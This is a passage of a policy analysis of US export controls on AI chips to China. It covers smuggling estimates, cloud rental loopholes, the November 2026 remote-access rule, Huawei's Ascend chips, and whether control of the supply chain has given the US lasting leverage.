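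The H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed but more and faster memory, so it is good for inference but poor for training. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Together they were as fast as about 220,000 H100s, which implies roughly 1.5 million chips. The United States eased the restriction that July, but China then limited H20 imports.

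Some of China's access to advanced chips resulted from where BIS set the limits in its first rule. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until November 2023. That training run is evidence that the rule was badly designed, but it doesn't show that a government can't withhold chips.

### Diversion through intermediaries

Smugglers usually buy chips in a country where the sale is legal and then send them on. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two main routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, a working cloud company buys in bulk from server makers and forwards part of the order. Most of the Chinese sellers who spoke to journalists said they used simple tricks, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records,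 trade data and corporate data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so sellers can advertise them. CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces in a search they did not consider exhaustive. The stock that sellers mentioned implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

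CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It extrapolated from known cases by running a model many times with random values for the unknowns, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, but CNAS's range for that share is 1% to 40%.

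Epoch AI's newer estimate extends through the end of 2025 and adjusts for chip speed. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two calculations. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news reports. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000). After an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, it gave 700,000.

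The weakest input to Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. For the same set of known cases, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total in that set. One involves servers made by the American company Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

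Epoch AI's estimate is close to CNAS's for 2024 and to a figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Their agreement provides less support than three independent estimates would, because Epoch AI built its black-market calculation on CNAS's model and the ChinaTalk analyst started from CNAS's 2024 figure.

Customs records provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A gap this large fits the other evidence, though two countries' records can differ for innocent reasons. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and Malaysia is only one route.

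SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimating that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be enough power for about 1.2 million H100s in ordinary servers, which is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range. The comparison is rough because the SemiAnalysis figure dates from almost a year later and newer chips do more computing per watt.

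Researchers had expected smuggling to grow, and it did. According to Epoch AI, CNAS considered the volume relatively low in a late 2023 analysis but predicted larger schemes. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* also described smuggling as limited at the time and warned that rising Chinese demand could increase it.

### Megaspeed and the criminal cases

Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold computing time to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Renting out chips this way was generally legal, but sending them to China required a licence. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nobody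 has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open. The departments referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" and did not accuse Megaspeed of a crime.

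Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He said Nvidia stopped selling to the company after it seemed unwilling, during inspections, to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes. But he also said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

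According to the joint statement, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged seventeen defendants in six investigations of alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. In the largest case, they accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of these servers in China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half reached the country.

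These prosecutions came after years of limited enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases had probably made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also order chips openly through a subsidiary in another country and keep them there. BIS has required a licence for such sales since 17 November 2023. The requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a sale to a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary needs a licence even if the chips never leave Singapore.

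In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule also moved the headquarters requirement into a new section of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters began asking whether the older headquarters requirement still applied. In May 2026, Congress's audit office concluded that the announcement itself counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

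BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that the headquarters requirement had applied throughout. It allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using their existing chips until further notice. This suggests BIS thought some data centres might be relying on the looser reading.

Nobody appears to have published a separate estimate of how many chips overseas subsidiaries bought. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude these purchases because they cover only chips that physically entered China. In September 2025, BIS extended some of its controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027. The suspension probably matters less for AI chips than for other goods, since the headquarters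 requirement already covers subsidiaries with a Chinese ultimate parent.

### Renting chips in other countries

A company can use chips by renting them, without owning or importing them. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could lawfully have shipped to that company.

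ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a documented example of a restricted buyer using advanced chips. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, Spring, rented the chips in a Norwegian data centre belonging to the British company Nscale. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The cluster had about as many chips as the one DeepSeek used for V3, but each B200 is more than twice as fast as the H800s in DeepSeek's cluster.

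The total amount of compute that Chinese customers have rented is much less certain than the amount smuggled. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper bound of about 9 million H100-equivalents, which is how many were available to rent out of the roughly 20 million that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Chinese customers surely rented far less. The essay's lower bound comes from deals that journalists have confirmed.

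*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, and 660,000 from smuggling. If Grunewald's share applied to the same date, Chinese companies would have been renting somewhat under 500,000 more. This calculation is rough because the two estimates are more than six months apart and may define China's compute differently. The uncertainty is partly a result of policy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

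### The rule of November 2026

Sastry and colleagues described cloud rental as a way around the controls in February 2024. BIS acted against it 33 months later, with the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule's limit for Chinese companies is about 750 H100s, equivalent to about 330 B200s. ByteDance's cluster in Norway was at least six times that size, though the exemption for recommender systems might cover some of its use.

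Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer chips if it knows they will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount. The rule doesn't treat the rental itself as an export. If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the limit, the party making that change needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide on applications case by case.

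Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This requirement may be the hardest part of the rule to enforce, because the chips have already been delivered. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments open to dispute.

To curb physical smuggling, the rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it may impose import restrictions or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule formally repeals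 the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

The delay seems to have been at least partly political. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, although BIS normally drafts such rules itself. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pressed for action for months and that Commerce had stood in the way.

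Nvidia had begun limiting rentals shortly before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company told overseas partners that at least 51% of their business had to come from customers outside China. By early December the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, too short to measure its effect.

### How much the controls still denied

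To judge the controls, we need to compare the number of chips that leaked with the number Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents from all sources, including smuggling and Chinese factories. If Chinese companies would have bought a fifth of the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025, or 4 million, the controls kept out at least 2.1 million, about three times as many as smugglers brought in. But if they would have bought only a tenth, they ended up with nearly as much compute as they wanted.

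Prices are better evidence that buyers couldn't get all the chips they wanted. If smugglers could easily meet demand, competition would push the price in China down towards the American price plus the cost and risk of smuggling. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips typically sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. The B300 is newer than most of the chips in Epoch AI's cases, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. The open sale of these servers shows that banned chips still reach China, but the price suggests that the controls make advanced chips much scarcer there.

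Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, the years with the best data. It also found that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so smuggling at least kept pace with the market. Part of the increase came from the ban on the H20, which pushed buyers towards illegal chips. The higher prices of late 2026 may mean that investigations and Nvidia's restrictions have since reduced the supply, but they could also reflect growing demand.

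Export controls did not cut Chinese developers off from American chips. CNAS looked at 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was known, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. Some of the others probably used chips that were legal when their owners bought them, so this count doesn't measure smuggling.

How well the controls work depends mostly on how many chips a buyer wants. One Chinese vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000, about the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. A buyer with enough money can therefore get enough chips for a training run like V3's despite the controls. But SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute smuggled into China through 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate. To build a cluster that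 size, a Chinese developer would have needed nearly all the smuggled chips in the country and hundreds of thousands more.

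## Has control of the chip supply chain given lasting leverage?

A Chinese developer that can't import enough advanced chips could buy Chinese ones instead. Export controls therefore work only while China can't make good AI chips in large numbers. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that China could remain unable to do so for many years if a few countries stopped selling it the machines its factories needed.

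### The case for chokepoints

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) wrote that China could hardly build advanced chip factories, or keep existing ones up to date, unless the United States, Japan and the Netherlands continued to sell it equipment. They did not expect this to change soon. Another CSET brief gave a shorter horizon, with lithography controls expected to keep China dependent on imported AI chips in the near to medium term.

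In lithography, a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. The best older machines, called immersion scanners, use light of 193 nanometres (nm), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm. Khan reported that one of ASML's EUV scanners has about 100,000 parts and 2 kilometres of hosing.

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length, such as "7 nm", and each new generation fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area. According to Khan, immersion scanners could mass-produce chips down to 7 nm, but 5 nm required EUV. The Dutch government had stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines to China in 2019, so Chinese factories already faced a limit at about 7 nm.

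CSET considered that limit too weak. It estimated that chips from the generation just before 5 nm cost less than twice as much for the same performance, so China could make up much of the difference by spending more. If China lost the equipment for 16 nm and below, its best chips would be about five times as costly, rising to 13 times if it lost the equipment for 28 nm and below. CSET therefore wanted the Netherlands and Japan to withhold immersion scanners too. It estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed, but added that "a surprise is possible".

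CSET recommended almost the opposite for finished chips. Exporters should refuse the Chinese military and human-rights abusers but keep selling widely for peaceful commercial use. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese state subsidies to the domestic industry were about $15 billion. Continued sales would pay for American research and leave Chinese factories with fewer customers. In October 2022, the United States instead restricted both AI chips and chipmaking machines.

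### Is supply still concentrated?

Khan estimated that in 2019 American companies contributed 39% of the value of the world's chip supply chain, companies in Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea another 53%, and Chinese companies 6%. The most important individual steps were even more concentrated, and most of them still are.

| Step | Around 2019 | More recent |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips for other firms | TSMC 54% (logic chips only) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4% (second quarter of 2026) |
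| EUV machines | ASML 100% | ASML still the only seller |
| Graphics processors | Nvidia 73% of standalone processors | Nvidia over 90% of those for data centres (early 2024) |
| DRAM, the main working memory | Chinese firms under 1% | China's CXMT about 4% (mid-2025) |

The TSMC figure for 2026 is a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). It covers a slightly different market from Khan's 54%, and both are shares of revenue, so they rise when TSMC raises its prices. Even so, TSMC's revenue was about 13 times that of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in one quarter, to more than $3 billion. Much of SMIC's business is in older chips, so its revenue is a poor measure of how many AI chips it can make.

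Ordinary memory is the clearest exception, as Khan expected. Khan doubted that memory chips would remain a major chokepoint, because they are easier to make than processors and compete mostly on price. But AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM placed next to the processor and is much harder to make. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market for it, and the United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024.

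### Has China found substitutes?

CSET had advised the countries that make chipmaking machines to restrict exports of those machines jointly. The United States acted first, in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own controls in 2023. Chinese chipmakers used the interval to stock up on foreign machines, including immersion scanners.

In 2020, SMIC could process only about 6,000 wafers a month at 14 nm, or 0.2% of the world's capacity for processors at 16 nm and below. It then advanced faster than this suggested. In July 2022, three months before the American controls, the chip analysis firm TechInsights identified a 7 nm chip from SMIC. A year later it found a 7 nm SMIC processor in a Huawei phone. By December 2025 TechInsights had identified a newer SMIC process that improved on the 7 nm one but still had a much lower transistor density than TSMC's and Samsung's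 5 nm processes.

SMIC reached these levels with immersion scanners by splitting each dense pattern into several simpler ones and exposing the wafer once for each. The extra steps take time, and each one can ruin the chip. SMIC can therefore make fairly advanced chips, but fewer working ones per machine and at a higher cost. This is close to what Khan's analysis implied for a country with immersion scanners but no EUV. It contradicts the stronger idea that China could not make advanced chips at all, but SMIC relied on imported machines that CSET had wanted to withhold.

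It is too early to judge CSET's forecast about EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. CSET's minimum of a decade ends in 2031 and applies to machines good enough for commercial production, which usually take years to develop after a first prototype. If China meets either date, the forecast will look about right or slightly too long.

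#### Huawei's chips

Huawei designs Ascend, China's leading line of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger data centre held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, or 11% of all those sold, which implies total sales of roughly 950,000. That many 910Cs would be about as fast as 725,000 H100s. American companies sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s from 2022 to 2025.

Even these 910Cs may be weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make. The think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, for companies secretly buying for Huawei. Each 910C contains two dies. If all of TSMC's dies worked, they would have been enough for about a million 910Cs, slightly more than the total implied by Epoch AI's figures. SMIC also makes Ascend dies, so some of the chips sold were certainly Chinese-made,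 but 910C sales can't show how many.

The next generation, the Ascend 950, is a better test of substitution. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), the system was already handling a large volume of real user traffic. On the 950DT version of the chip, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, half of all answers started within 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek said its own operations had proved that the new Chinese chips could serve AI models to the highest standards, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

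This is strong evidence that Huawei's chips are good enough for inference at a leading Chinese company. The speeds don't show how many users a chip can serve at once or what each answer costs, and DeepSeek's statement was about serving a model, not training one. Publishing the code also reduces Nvidia's advantage in software. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) notes that the release includes DeepSeek's optimisations, so other companies can adopt them without repeating the work.

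In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) explain why Huawei and DeepSeek need each other. Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove that its chips work for top models, while DeepSeek has the models but "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026)). According to the specifications Huawei announced in 2025, a 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, so the cluster would equal roughly 80,000 H100s. That is about the same as Huawei's Horinger site and 7% of Colossus 2. China has a working substitute but cannot yet produce it on anything like the American scale.

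### Why is the model gap so small?

By Epoch AI's median estimates, China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Yet AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models, including two Chinese ones, were only four to seven months behind leading closed models on cyberattack tests. That gap looks too small if compute matters as much as these researchers believed.

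Part of the answer is that the leading models improve very quickly, so even a large deficit in compute amounts to a short delay. Suppose that Chinese developers know the same methods as American ones but train with less compute. The delay in years is then:

Delay = ln(compute deficit) ÷ ln(yearly gain from methods × yearly growth in training compute)

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth each year. Training compute for notable models grew about 4-fold a year in the record that Sastry and colleagues used. Multiplying the two rates means the leading models' effective compute grows 24-fold a year, which gives the following delays.

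| Compute deficit in the training run | Delay |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 9 months |
| 30-fold | 13 months |
| 100-fold | 17 months |

A company with a tenth of its rival's training compute would therefore be only about nine months behind. If methods improved 3-fold a year instead of 6-fold, the lag would be 11 months. Even a lag of months can mean a large difference in ability, like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest test network.

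A country's share of the world's chips is also a poor guide to the size of its best training run. American companies divide their compute among several competing developers, and use much of it for inference and experiments. A Chinese developer can concentrate its compute on one model. Some Chinese developers also use smuggled chips or rent chips abroad, and these don't appear in official trade figures. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) states that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, but doesn't describe them. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens told the outlet that this training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

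These explanations may not be enough. Z.ai used about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train GLM-5, while xAI used at least 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 a year earlier. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, matching Grok 3 a year later should still have taken about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times what Z.ai used to pre-train GLM-5. Yet on one AISI test, GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model newer than Grok 3. Z.ai may have used much more compute for later training or for the successor, its methods may have been unusually efficient, or it may have trained on the answers of stronger models. The published figures don't show which of these mattered most.

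American companies widely use Chinese models despite China's shortage of chips. This is possible because when a developer releases a model's parameters, whoever downloads them supplies the chips to run it. An American company can run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware in an American data centre without using any of China's chips. The shortage also gives Chinese developers a reason to release their models, since they can reach foreign customers they lack the chips to serve themselves.

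The deficit is more likely to matter in work that needs many chips every day, such as serving hundreds of millions of people, running large numbers of AI agents, or testing many research ideas at once. Tests that compare one model with another don't measure these effects. They also cover only models that companies have released or shared with testers, so they could miss a larger gap in internal models.

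### Would governments keep the controls in place?

Even complete control of a chokepoint gives no leverage if the countries that hold it keep changing their policies. CSET's plan required several governments to maintain a strict policy for a decade or more, but American policy on finished chips changed direction repeatedly within two years.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule | |
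| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | Announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | |
| July to September 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Discourages companies from buying H20s |
| October 2025 | | Announces much wider rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends its rule on affiliates of restricted companies | Suspends the wider controls for a year |
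| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for the H200 | |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule | Still withholds approval for large H200 imports |

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt to use the concentrated supply chain to influence AI worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps on imports, and China and other embargoed states remained barred. The rule was also the first export control to cover the parameters of some of the most advanced closed models.

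The Diffusion Rule lasted four months in practice. Companies and partner governments protested, and BIS gave up on the rule in May 2025, promising a replacement. Morrison Foerster notes that the outlines of the new system were never fully settled. When BIS repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model parameters, it kept a provision that extends American jurisdiction to advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. The United States therefore kept the legal power to use the chokepoint worldwide after abandoning its plan for using it.

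#### The H20 and H200

The US government effectively stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. Export controls are meant to stop sales that threaten national security, and a payment does not seem to make a dangerous sale any safer.

Allowing sales of the H200 was a bigger concession. The chip is as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory, so it suits training as well as inference. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. The chips had to enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba,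 Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Officials seem to have been eager for the sales to go through. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals. Records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

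Beijing delayed the H200 shipments, and Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Their compute equals almost a third of China's total AI compute at the end of 2025, and nearly equals Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into the country by that date.

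Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's new interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not give a reason.

Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. CSET had recommended selling finished chips to China partly to deny Chinese factories that demand, but this would work only if China was willing to buy them. CSET thought China was unlikely to impose drastic restrictions on foreign companies because they would damage its own economy. It did not anticipate that Beijing would accept a shortage of AI chips to protect Huawei's market.

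#### Rare earths

China also holds chokepoints, such as rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and some steps of chipmaking. In 2021, CSET noted that China processed virtually all of the world's supply. It warned that China might restrict that supply in retaliation for chip controls, but it expected other countries to find new sources, as they had begun to do after China briefly cut exports in 2010. China's share of rare earth mining fell from 97% to 71% by 2018, though mining was not the hardest step to replace.

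China imposed the April 2025 restrictions mainly in response to American tariffs. The wider restrictions in October were much closer to the case CSET described. They came ten days after BIS extended its controls to affiliates of restricted companies, and they provided for individual review of exports used to make advanced chips. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which China suspended the October restrictions for a year and the United States suspended the affiliates rule.

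China had therefore used one chokepoint to win relief from controls based on another. Its leverage was limited, because the exchange left American limits on advanced chips and chipmaking machines in place. That leverage could weaken as other countries build refineries, and American leverage could weaken as China builds chip factories. CSET knew in 2021 that American refineries were planned, but four years later China still had enough control of refining to force a bargain.

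Pressure also comes from inside the United States. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule of November 2026 could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. With that much revenue at stake, companies will keep lobbying, and each new administration or summit is a chance to revisit the controls.

### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

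Supporters of the controls can point out that five years after CSET's reports, no Chinese company sells an EUV machine, Huawei's total output is a small fraction of American sales, and DeepSeek can't get the compute it wants. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, so it would have tried to replace American chips even without the controls. On this reading, the controls made an existing effort slower and more expensive.

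Critics can point out that the controls gave Huawei customers. In 2020, Chinese AI developers had little reason to adapt their software to an unproven domestic chip when they could buy Nvidia's. Now one of the best of them is adapting its software and releasing the results for free. An early sign of this shift came in 2019, when the United States restricted sales to Huawei and the company began switching to non-American suppliers. CSET itself listed faster Chinese investment among the likely responses to export controls.

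Both effects can be real because restricting finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while restricting chipmaking machines limits how many Chinese factories can make. The United States did both, but the machine controls began late and let some machines through, and the chip controls were inconsistent. Together, they increased demand for Huawei's chips and limited what it could sell.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

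- **Free choice.** If Chinese companies could buy either chip without interference from either government, their orders would show how good the substitute is. The H200 episode suggests that many still prefer Nvidia, since Beijing had to hold the chips back.
- **Output from Chinese parts.** If Huawei's production keeps growing after its stocks of TSMC dies and foreign memory run out, China is replacing the supply chain and not just using up what it imported.
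- **Chinese machines.** New factories that work without foreign equipment would be the strongest sign of lasting substitution. Commercial EUV before 2031 would beat CSET's forecast, though this alone wouldn't prove that the controls were the cause.
- **Training.** A leading Chinese model trained from start to finish on Ascend chips would show more independence than serving one does.

None of these tests fully shows what would have happened without the controls. The best available comparison may be between the parts of the industry that the United States restricted early and those it left alone. If Chinese companies advanced just as quickly in both, the controls probably made little difference to their progress.

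### Leverage over safety

CSET wanted to use the supply chain to promote safe and ethical AI development, as well as to gain an advantage over China. Its 2021 brief included a separate proposal for AI chips, which began with reports on who bought them and how many. The United States and its allies could then restrict chip access for developers whose unsafe or unethical work might start a "race to the bottom" on safety. Any developer of concern could in principle earn access by behaving carefully.

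Governments have mostly used the leverage for other purposes. The controls of 2022 and 2023 were meant to hold back a military and technological rival. In 2025 and 2026, the United States also used access to chips to raise money and in trade talks with China. BIS says the November 2026 rule is meant to protect national security by preventing companies from getting around existing limits on sensitive technology. The rule applies whether or not a data centre's customers test their models for dangerous capabilities.

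The Diffusion Rule came closest to CSET's proposal because it would have controlled where the most advanced models' parameters could go and required some foreign data centres to protect them from theft. But these were security conditions, and BIS never enforced them. None of the American chip rules described here has made a sale depend on how safely the buyer develops AI.

Using chips to influence safety would also require offering to sell them in return for changes in safety practices. A Chinese company that expects to be refused whatever it does has no reason to make those changes. An offer could give it a reason, but only if the US government honored the offer from year to year and the Chinese government let the company accept.
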